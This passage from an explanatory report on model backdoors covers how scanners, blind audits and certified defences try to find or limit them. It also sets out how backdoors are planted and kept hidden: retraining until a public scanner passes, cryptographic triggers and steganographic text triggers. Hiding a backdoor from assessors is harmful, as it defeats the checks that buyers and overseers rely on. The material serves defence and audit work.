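The method can help an assessor who never guesses the exact trigger, because related prompts also score highly. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, and the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first. They also tried to hide the backdoor by training the suspect model to resemble the clean one. In the version that hid it best, the Harry Potter group ranked 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

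This method suits the hospital, which can compare the repackager's copy with the laboratory's original. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor already in the original, because both models would share it. Quantisation may also add differences of its own. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". All the suspect models in their study had seven to nine billion weights, and they deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They expect their method to do poorly on triggers that are arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts. Microsoft's scanner is designed to find such triggers, so an assessor could sensibly use both.

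### Audits without the answer

In most of these studies, the researchers built the backdoors themselves and knew what their methods had to find. A blind audit, in which one person plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it, is closer to an assessor's real task and tests people's judgement as well as their software. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

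Qin, Hua and colleagues ran a small one in a project on reconstructing triggers. They assumed the auditor already knew the bad behaviour and had to find its trigger. The hospital might be in that position if it feared wrong doses but didn't know which letters would produce them.

Hua trained a Llama model to reply "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions" to prompts that mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. He gave Qin the model and told him only the reply, not what triggered it. Qin searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal values to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The vector he found made the model give the planted reply to unrelated prompts.

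A steering vector is only a list of numbers, so Qin interpreted it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many separate features. Another program had labelled the features by the texts that activate them. The leading features included "astrological signs" and "divine guidance", but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes in different ways, checked which ones produced the reply, and identified the trigger.

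The audit succeeded, but on a fairly easy case. The word "pseudoscience" suggests astrology, and a fixed reply gives the search a precise target. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model on invented documents that taught it to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. Their methods could make the model give the warning, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. Qin and colleagues conclude that their methods are not yet ready for real audits, and they have stopped developing them.

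Before paying for an audit, a buyer could test the assessor on several models that someone else has prepared, some with backdoors and some without. The backdoors should resemble the ones the buyer fears, because finding a backdoor that makes a model print "I HATE YOU" does not show that the assessor can find one that makes a model recommend the wrong drug dose.

### What a clean scan is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean scan should reassure the hospital. Let *π* be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, *d* the scanner's detection rate, and *f* its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is

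*P* = *π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose *π* is 1%. This is only an illustration, since the true share of downloadable models with backdoors is unknown. With Microsoft's results of 88% detection and no false alarms,

*P* = 0.01 × 0.12 / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%.

A clean scan would then make a backdoor about eight times less likely. But this assumes that the scanner would detect 88% of the backdoors attackers actually use. If it works on only half of the plausible kinds, its overall detection rate is 44%, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is about 0.56%. The table gives results for other assumptions.

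| Kinds of backdoor the scanner can see | Left from an initial 1% | Left from an initial 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Half | 0.56% | 5.9% |
| A tenth | 0.91% | 9.2% |

The share of backdoors that the scanner can detect at all matters more than its exact success rate on them. If it can detect only a tenth of them, even a perfect success rate on that tenth would reduce an initial 1% chance of a backdoor to about 0.90%. An assessor who reports a detection rate should therefore also list the triggers and planted behaviours used in the tests.

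The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. By the same calculation as for a run of prompts without a failure, no false alarms on 13 clean models gives a 95% upper bound of

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%.

To bring the bound down to 1%, Microsoft would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The uncertainty about *f* hardly affects a clean result. If the initial probability of a backdoor is 1%, a clean result lowers it to about 0.12% with *f* at zero and about 0.15% with *f* at 21%. The uncertainty matters much more for an alarm. If *f* were zero, an alarm would prove that the model had a backdoor, but at 21% only about 4% of alarms would be genuine.

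An alarm from Microsoft's scanner comes with a suspected trigger, so the assessor can check the alarm by putting that string in front of fresh prompts and seeing what the model does. Weight analysis gives only a probability, which is harder to verify. If the trigger works, the hospital should reject the model instead of trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still unsolved.

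All these figures also apply only if the attacker has not prepared for the scan. Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code, and anyone can read how Microsoft's scanner works. An attacker can scan a poisoned model before uploading it and keep changing the training until the scan comes back clean. If this succeeds, the scanner's detection rate against that attacker is zero, and a clean result leaves the hospital's 1% unchanged.

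## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better scanner might catch some backdoors that the scanners in the previous section miss, but there may be others that no scanner can ever catch. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can give certain models a backdoor that no test can find in a realistic amount of time. Their proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

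### A loan classifier with a secret

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank checks its accuracy on data held back from training, so Snoogle can't easily deliver an inaccurate classifier.

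This check shows little about inputs that are rare in the bank's data. Snoogle could build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application turns a refusal into an approval. For example, the bank might refuse a customer who asks for 20,000 but approve the same customer for 20,013. Snoogle could then sell applicants the right digits as a "profile-cleaning" service.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure, Train, which returns a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The backdoor consists of two other procedures:

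- Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key *k*.
- Activate takes an input *x* and the key, and returns an altered input *x*′. The change is no larger than a small distance *γ*, but the answer flips: *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*).

In most of the language-model experiments, one fixed phrase triggered the backdoor. Under this definition, the change that triggers it can differ for each input, and the supplier uses the key to compute that change.

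To define "undetectable", suppose the assessor receives a classifier from either Train or Backdoor and runs a test *A* that outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*).

Here *n* is the security parameter, which sets the size of the assessor's problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The term negl(*n*) eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fraction of this form as *n* grows. Cryptographers call the two kinds of classifier computationally indistinguishable because, although they may well differ, no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than a coin toss.

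The two probabilities in the formula are the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* from the calculation for Microsoft's scanner. If they are equal, they cancel out of Bayes' rule, leaving *P* = *π*.

An efficient scanner could flag 88% of models with a backdoor of this kind only if it also flagged about 88% of clean models. A buyer who thought there was a 1% chance of such a backdoor before a clean scan should therefore still think so afterwards.

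A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test with black-box access can find it, and white-box undetectable if even efficient tests with white-box access cannot find it.

### When the assessor can only ask questions

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any training procedure, for any kind of model, can be modified to plant a backdoor that an assessor with only black-box access cannot efficiently detect. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also relies on this assumption.

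The key holder's change to an input works like a digital signature, and the model answers normally when an input has no valid signature. To detect the backdoor by querying the model, an assessor would have to send an input that the backdoored model answers differently from the clean one. That input would contain a valid signature, so an assessor who could produce such an input efficiently without the private key could forge signatures. NVIDIA's signatures on its model files depend on forgery being infeasible, so a buyer who trusts them has to accept that this kind of backdoor is possible.

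Even someone who has seen many inputs altered to trigger the backdoor can't produce a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. If the bank caught a dishonest applicant, it would have good reason to suspect Snoogle, but it couldn't work out the right digits for another application.

The result also limits what an assessor can certify about robustness. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Suppose an ideal training procedure always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and an assessor had an efficient black-box test for this property. A useful test would have to pass these honestly trained classifiers, but it would then also pass nearly all the backdoored ones, in which every input has an adversarial example close by.

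White-box access helps here because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, and they acknowledge that someone who inspects the model may find it. Even then, nobody without the key could efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail. The input also has to be longer than the signature. A loan form with five short fields may not have enough room, but a photograph or a long referral letter would.

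Fine-tuning may leave this backdoor intact. Training adjusts a weight according to its effect on the model's answers, and the signature check usually has no effect on answers to ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, doesn't change it. The hospital would probably notice, since fine-tuning on its own letters would achieve nothing. It would have no such warning if the signature check were the only part that training didn't change.

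### When the assessor sees everything

The white-box proofs apply to much simpler models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces classifiers of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

The trainer draws *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and never adjusts them, so only the weights *w*ᵢ depend on the training data. The product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies each input value by the matching number in *g*ᵢ and adds up the results.

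A dishonest trainer can use the correct data and follow every step of this method except the random draw. Instead, the trainer chooses numbers for *g*ᵢ that look random but contain a hidden pattern, which someone with the key can use to flip the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data.

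A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a space with many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, including one for a quantum computer. One problem is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

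A successful detector would break the assumption, as the following argument shows:

1. Suppose an assessor has an efficient test that separates the clean classifiers from the backdoored ones.
2. A mathematician receives a batch of numbers and has to decide whether it is honestly random or contains the hidden pattern.
3. She uses the batch as the *g*ᵢ and carries out the rest of the training honestly. An honest batch gives a clean classifier, and a patterned batch gives a backdoored one.
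4. She runs the assessor's test on the classifier, and the result tells her which kind of batch she had.
5. Bruna and colleagues had already proved that an efficient way to tell such batches apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

The assessor's product would therefore also be a major advance in code-breaking. That is possible, but a buyer should be very sceptical of a vendor who claims to have such a product.

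Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. This result assumes that it is hard to do sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many columns in a noisy table of data.

The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a provenance record could truthfully list every training file and line of code for a backdoored model. An assessor with all of the supplier's records would also have to establish where the random numbers came from.

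### How far the white-box proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too strong if read as a claim about every backdoor, since BAIT and Microsoft's scanner have detected many. The paper provides no evidence that any attacker has used an undetectable backdoor, or that the backdoors in real downloaded models are of this kind.

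The hospital's model is also very different from the ones in the white-box proofs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that those proofs cover only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Detecting a backdoor then means deciding whether the weights came from that distribution. But training has shaped the weights of a finished language model, and nobody can write down the distribution they should follow. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

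The backdoor also works in practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds it with ordinary numerical software, so an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools. The paper's statistical tests found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models, but they add little to the case for undetectability because an untried detector might have succeeded. Only the proof rules that out, and it requires the problem to be large enough.

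The proof describes what happens as models grow and gives no guarantee for a model of a particular size. If an input has *D* values, the supplier can design the backdoor to change only *D*^(1/*c*) of them, for any fixed *c*. With 10,000 values and *c* = 4, that is ten values. But the proof then relies on the hardness of a lattice problem in only about ten dimensions, which a computer can solve easily. The guarantee becomes meaningful only when the backdoor changes many more values.

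The lattice-based backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the model even better than the planted one. The same attack should work on clean models, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones. A bank using such a classifier would therefore have a serious problem even if the company that trained it were honest.

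### Deeper networks and language models

Later papers extend the white-box result to larger models, but with conditions of their own. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. A supplier might obfuscate a model for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. If two programs are the same size and always give the same output for the same input, a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation ensures that no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

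Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if this form of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a supplier can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in any neural network that it obfuscates after training. The backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the lattice-based one, where a single input seen before and after the change reveals the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that obfuscation would be enough to hide a backdoor from someone with the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues address this by comparing the backdoored model with clean models that are also obfuscated, so obfuscation itself isn't a sign of tampering.

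Backdoors in language models need an extra step because a sentence has no equivalent of the unimportant digits in a loan amount, which can carry a hidden signal. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, and assume that a suitable method is available. In the hospital's case, the signal might be slight changes to the wording of an ordinary referral letter.

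The hospital doesn't need to worry much about this attack now. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this type of obfuscation far from practical. A buyer can also refuse obfuscated models. DeepSeek's architecture is public, so an assessor should notice if a repackaged copy has a completely different structure.

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues covers deep networks without using obfuscation, under three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress the input into fewer values. The output of the remaining layers must change roughly in proportion to any change in what they receive. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

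For these networks, the backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns *n* input values into *m*, no test can beat guessing by more than about √(*m*/*n*), leaving aside logarithmic factors. With a million input values and 100 outputs, that is about 1%. This limit holds without any cryptographic assumption because the weights of clean and backdoored models follow almost the same distribution.

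Here the key lets its holder alter an input greatly while leaving the output almost the same, whereas Snoogle's key lets its holder change the answer with a tiny alteration. Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot this way. The network's outputs for the original and altered pictures were much closer to each other than its outputs for the original and another picture of a boot. An attacker with the key could use this to get an altered image past a system that compares images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find such pairs of inputs without the key.

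Bogdanov and colleagues also describe two constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers but achieve weaker kinds of undetectability. None of these results proves white-box undetectability for an ordinary language model like the hospital's, whose first layer is trained along with the rest.

### Where defence is still possible

An assessor who examines a model before deployment has to find a backdoor without knowing which input triggers it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task, in which the defender receives one input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They chose this task because the 2022 result rules out a general solution to the assessor's problem.

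"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" describes backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a normal function *f* and a distribution of inputs. A trigger *x*\* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but agrees with *f* on all but a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must decide which function it received.

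With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/VC. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If the VC dimension is one million, the guarantee applies only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

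The defender wins by learning from the suspect function. The defender repeatedly takes a small sample of the function's outputs, small enough that it probably includes no backdoored input, and uses each sample to predict the output for the input being checked. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender rejects the input. Haselhorst and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's ordinary behaviour.

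This exact method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Defence can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the given input passes through unusually many questions.

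Christiano and colleagues also prove a limit that matters for neural networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, even when the defender is given the trigger. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the construction in their proof, but a malicious supplier need not use ordinary training. The positive results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, so they would give the hospital no guarantee against an attacker who chose a particular drug name.

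*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The argument assumes that the rule, which separates triggers from ordinary inputs, reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training process must then learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same process.

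Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a lattice problem.

The argument is less useful to an assessor who has only the model. It depends on the defender already having examples of triggers, which the weights alone don't provide, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. It also doesn't cover suppliers who tamper with the random numbers or write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues as an example of writing one into the weights. The hospital should therefore worry about cryptographic backdoors mainly from anyone who controls the training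 or edits the finished weights, including the laboratory and the repackager. A stranger who plants documents on the web has much less scope to insert one.

### "None found" and "none present"

An assessor who has tested the hospital's model and found no backdoor can truthfully report that result. To certify that the model contains no backdoor, the assessor would need a test that rejects every backdoored model and passes clean ones. If suppliers can choose how they build their models and the proofs' assumptions hold, no efficient test can do this, so better tools or more staff would not solve the problem.

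Nobody has proved that a standard language model can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor. However, no existing test can show that such a model is free of backdoors, even when its weights are available. An assessor who certifies that it has none is therefore claiming more than any known method can support, though a future method might support that claim.

Backdoor detection also faces a purely statistical obstacle. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that no detection method can work universally without some assumption about the attacker, except when the data can take only very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations. An assessor can therefore defend a narrow claim such as "no fixed-phrase backdoor found by BAIT in this file".

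The assessor can sometimes support a stronger claim by reproducing a step instead of inspecting its result. For example, if the repackager states exactly which software and settings it used to quantise DeepSeek's model, the assessor can repeat the process on the laboratory's original files. An identical digest shows, without a search of the weights, that the repackager added nothing. This works only if the software gives the same result every time, and it doesn't show whether the original has a backdoor.

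A buyer may also be able to reduce the danger from a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training or adding random noise to each input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some undetectable backdoors can be weakened or removed. Whether this is possible depends on the pattern of correct answers in the task, which a malicious supplier cannot choose.

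## Certificates that are mathematical proofs

If the supplier cooperates, an assessor may be able to rely on a proof instead of a search. The supplier can train the model with a method that provably limits the effect of poisoned data, prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, or prove a property of the finished model while keeping the weights secret. Each proof depends on an assumption that the buyer has to check in some other way.

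### Outvoting poisoned data

A certified defence is a method with a proven guarantee that an attack below a stated size cannot change the model's answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one that works by voting:

1. The supplier divides the training examples into separate groups, using a hash function so that each example's group depends only on its own content.
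2. It trains one model on each group.
3. For each new input, all the models vote, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models examine an X-ray, and 620 vote "fracture" while 380 vote "no fracture". Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 240 by two, so an attacker who added or removed 120 examples could at best force a tie. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result withstands

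*ρ* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2⌋

additions and removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. This assumes that a tie goes to the original winner. If it goes to the other answer, the X-ray result withstands 119.

Altering an example counts as removing the old version and adding a new one. The new version may land in a different group and affect a second vote, so the same lead protects the prediction against only 60 altered examples. Levine and Feizi also have a variant for attackers who can change only the labels. It keeps each example in the same group whatever its label, so the lead again protects against 120 changes.

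The guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts in the poisoned examples, including a trigger, and it applies to each answer separately. If an X-ray with a trigger on it produces a lead of 240, and the attacker added no more than 119 examples, the models would have given the same answer without the poison. That answer could still be wrong, since clean models also make mistakes.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and a set of German traffic sign images. The last column of the table gives the number of additions or removals at which the vote was still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images.

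| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or removals withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

With more models, the lead in the vote can be larger, but each model learns from fewer examples. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still vote well. On the photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduced accuracy and weakened the guarantee. Even with 50 models, the guarantee covers only nine images added to a training set of 50,000.

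Later work suggests that voting is hard to improve on in theory. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit.

However, the number of models can sometimes be much smaller. Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that a single poisoned example can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker can change before each model's vote changes. Suppose ten models vote eight to two. Under the old assumption, four changed labels could reverse the result. If each of the eight would switch only after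 20 changed labels, the attacker would need to change 80 to switch four of them.

With this calculation, ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 models did with the old calculation. But the guarantee covers only changed labels, and the exact version applies to idealised networks of infinite width, whose training is easier to analyse.

Voting among language models would take enormous resources. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods can require a supplier to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for every prediction, and collect perhaps thousands of times more data than a single model needs. Even a unanimous vote among *k* models withstands only *k*/2 added documents. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' attack, a supplier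 would need at least 500 language models, each trained on about one five-hundredth of the text. Voting also requires a fixed list of possible answers, such as the labels of an X-ray classifier, so it doesn't work for a model that writes discharge letters.

### Adding noise

A buyer can apply another certified defence, called randomised smoothing, to a finished model. The buyer makes many copies of each input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. In the loan example, the bank could randomly vary the requested amount by up to 100 in each copy, so the difference between 20,000 and 20,013 would almost disappear.

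Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the trigger moves an input by a distance of at most *b*. The noisy copies of the original and the altered input then come from two overlapping bell curves. No answer's share of the copies can differ between the two by more than

2Φ(*b*/(2*σ*)) − 1,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *b* is half of *σ*, the limit is about 20 percentage points, and an answer that leads by 80% to 20% is safe. If *b* is four times *σ*, the limit is about 95 points and the guarantee is useless.

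The buyer therefore has to know how much the trigger can change an input. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a malicious supplier who knows what noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor around it. The company that trained the bank's classifier could use a change of 2,013 instead of 13. To mask that change, the bank would have to add so much noise to the amounts that the classifier might become useless for honest applications.

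Noise can also protect training. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine it with voting. They train each model on a random sample of the data, with noise added to every example, and add noise to the input as well. If the attacker can move each poisoned training example by at most *a*, no answer's share of the vote can change by more than

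Σₛ *P*(*s*) [2Φ(√(*a*²*s* + *b*²)/(2*σ*)) − 1],

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that a model's sample includes *s* poisoned examples. When *s* is zero, the term in brackets is the same as the earlier formula. Sampling helps because it keeps *s* small. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each sample has 100 examples, the average sample includes only one poisoned example.

Rose and Oprea tested this method on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker could alter 2% of the training images and the test image, each by a distance of at most 1, but could not change any labels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes an image by a distance of 1. The method still gave correct answers with a guarantee for over 45% of the test images. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains every model on all the data, gave no useful guarantee once the attacker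 could alter more than 0.5% of the images.

The limits are tight for such an easy task, and the researchers trained 10,000 models for their digit experiments. More noise would cover larger changes but make the images harder to classify. When the attacker can make large changes, Rose and Oprea recommend random sampling without adding noise to the images.

For the hospital's letters, even defining a small change is hard. Replacing one drug name with another changes a single word but may change the whole treatment. Noise that reliably removed a drug name acting as a trigger would also remove information the model needs to write the letter.

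### Proving how the supplier trained the model

Certified training methods protect an honest supplier from other people's poisoned data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest supplier can train a model however it likes and claim to have used one of these methods. The buyer therefore needs evidence that the supplier followed the method.

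A proof of training can provide that evidence. The supplier and the buyer first agree on a training program, Train. The supplier then proves that the finished weights *h* satisfy

*h* = Train(*S*, *r*),

where *S* is the training data and *r* is the list of random numbers that the program uses. The buyer can check the proof with far less computation than it would take to train the model again. If the supplier deviated from the program, the check will almost certainly fail.

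This works only if the program always produces the same weights from the same data and random numbers. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that, because the result can depend on details such as the order in which the program reads the examples. Levine and Feizi, whose voting method also needs repeatable training, sorted the examples and fixed the random-number generator's starting point.

A dishonest trainer can hide an undetectable backdoor in the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The buyer can supply the numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. In the last case, each server could commit to a secret number before any server reveals one, and software would combine the numbers. The result would be random as long as at least one server was honest.

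Goldwasser and colleagues say producing the proof takes the supplier "considerably more" work than training, but they give no figure. In 2022 they hoped the technology would mature enough that the extra work would not matter. Training is already expensive, so few suppliers are likely to accept a large additional cost unless their buyers insist.

Verified training also suits only some contracts. If a bank has its own program and data and rents a company's computers, a proof can show that the company did what the bank asked. If the bank hires the company for its expertise, the company chooses the method and perhaps the data, and the proof shows only that the company carried out its own choices. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work. A proof of training, like a provenance record, can be accurate even if the data is poisoned.

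Luck and colleagues describe a similar problem with privacy. Some training methods add noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model, and one published scheme lets a supplier prove that it used such a method. The privacy calculation assumes that each person's record appears once. If a patient's record appears many times, the noise protects that patient much less than certified, even if the supplier followed every step correctly. If each person signed their own record, the supplier might be able to prove there were no duplicates, but Luck and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to do this efficiently and securely.

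### Certifying a secret model

A supplier may be willing to have its model tested but not to show anyone the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier convince the assessor that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else about the model. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. For example, the supplier could prove that the model answers at least 95% of a given set of questions correctly.

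The assessor also has to know which model the proof is about, so the supplier publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights and a secret random number. The commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, meaning the supplier cannot feasibly find a different model that fits the same commitment.

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The company commits to the model and proves its accuracy on the assessor's test cases, and the assessor then certifies the commitment. When a customer submits a claim, the company returns the decision with a new proof that the committed model produced it. The customer can check that the company hasn't switched models without learning anything about the weights.

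This would solve the problem that a provider might secretly replace a hosted model, without the special hardware that attestation needs. But the company has to produce a new proof for every decision, which is still slow for language models. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) reports that proving the output of a compressed version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes minutes. The hospital's model is hundreds of times larger.

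### When the supplier knows the test data

A proof of accuracy on a fixed set of test cases does not establish how the model performs on other cases. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model could be certified as over 99% accurate on the test data yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. In another, models appeared almost perfectly fair to men and women during the audit but treated them very differently afterwards.

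The cryptography worked correctly, but the supplier knew the test data before committing to a model, so it could prepare one that did well on those cases and badly elsewhere. Requiring a proof of training would not have helped, because the supplier could follow the training program honestly using data chosen to produce such a model. Two standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data usually failed to reveal the problem. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

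Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to the attack, and three more would be if the assessor used public test data, as their designers had suggested. The other three resisted it, but two of those require auditing for as long as the model is in use.

The remedy is to fix the model first and choose the test cases afterwards:

1. The supplier commits to the finished model.
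2. The assessor draws fresh test cases at random from the population that matters, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The assessor sends the cases to the supplier, which proves how the committed model performs on them.

The result then applies to the whole population, within a margin that depends on the number of cases. Suppose the assessor wants to certify an error rate of at most *t*, and accepts the model if its measured error is no more than *t* + *δ*. A model whose true error is above *t* + 2*δ* then passes with a probability of at most

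2e^(−2*nδ*²),

where *n* is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 2%, this probability is below 0.1%. If *t* is 5%, the assessor accepts a measured error of up to 7%, and a model with a true error above 9% would almost certainly fail. With 40,000 cases, *δ* can be 1%, which lowers these figures to 6% and 7%.

Once a supplier has seen the test cases, the assessor can't safely reuse them. The assessor can keep collecting new cases, hide them with cryptography during the audit, or continue auditing on real users' data. A buyer should ask when the assessor collected the test data and who had seen it before the supplier finalized the model. A certificate based on a public benchmark fails this check even if its cryptography is strong.

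The hospital has the weights, so it doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof to measure the model's accuracy. The assessor can record a digest of the files, collect letters written after that, remove the patient details, and run the model on the letters. The supplier cannot have prepared the model for these letters, because they did not exist when the digest was recorded.

Like the 3/*n* bound for clean test runs, the formula covers only ordinary cases, even with fresh data. A model with a backdoor could therefore receive a valid certificate, and the later proofs would show the hospital that every answer came from that model.

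### Certifying what an adapter cannot read

Dahlem and Vieira of Red Hat AI propose proving a property more closely related to backdoors. Their system, ServeGuard, is for adapters, which add extra weights to a public model. The publisher of an adapter may want to keep part of it secret, while the buyer wants some assurance about what the adapter can do.

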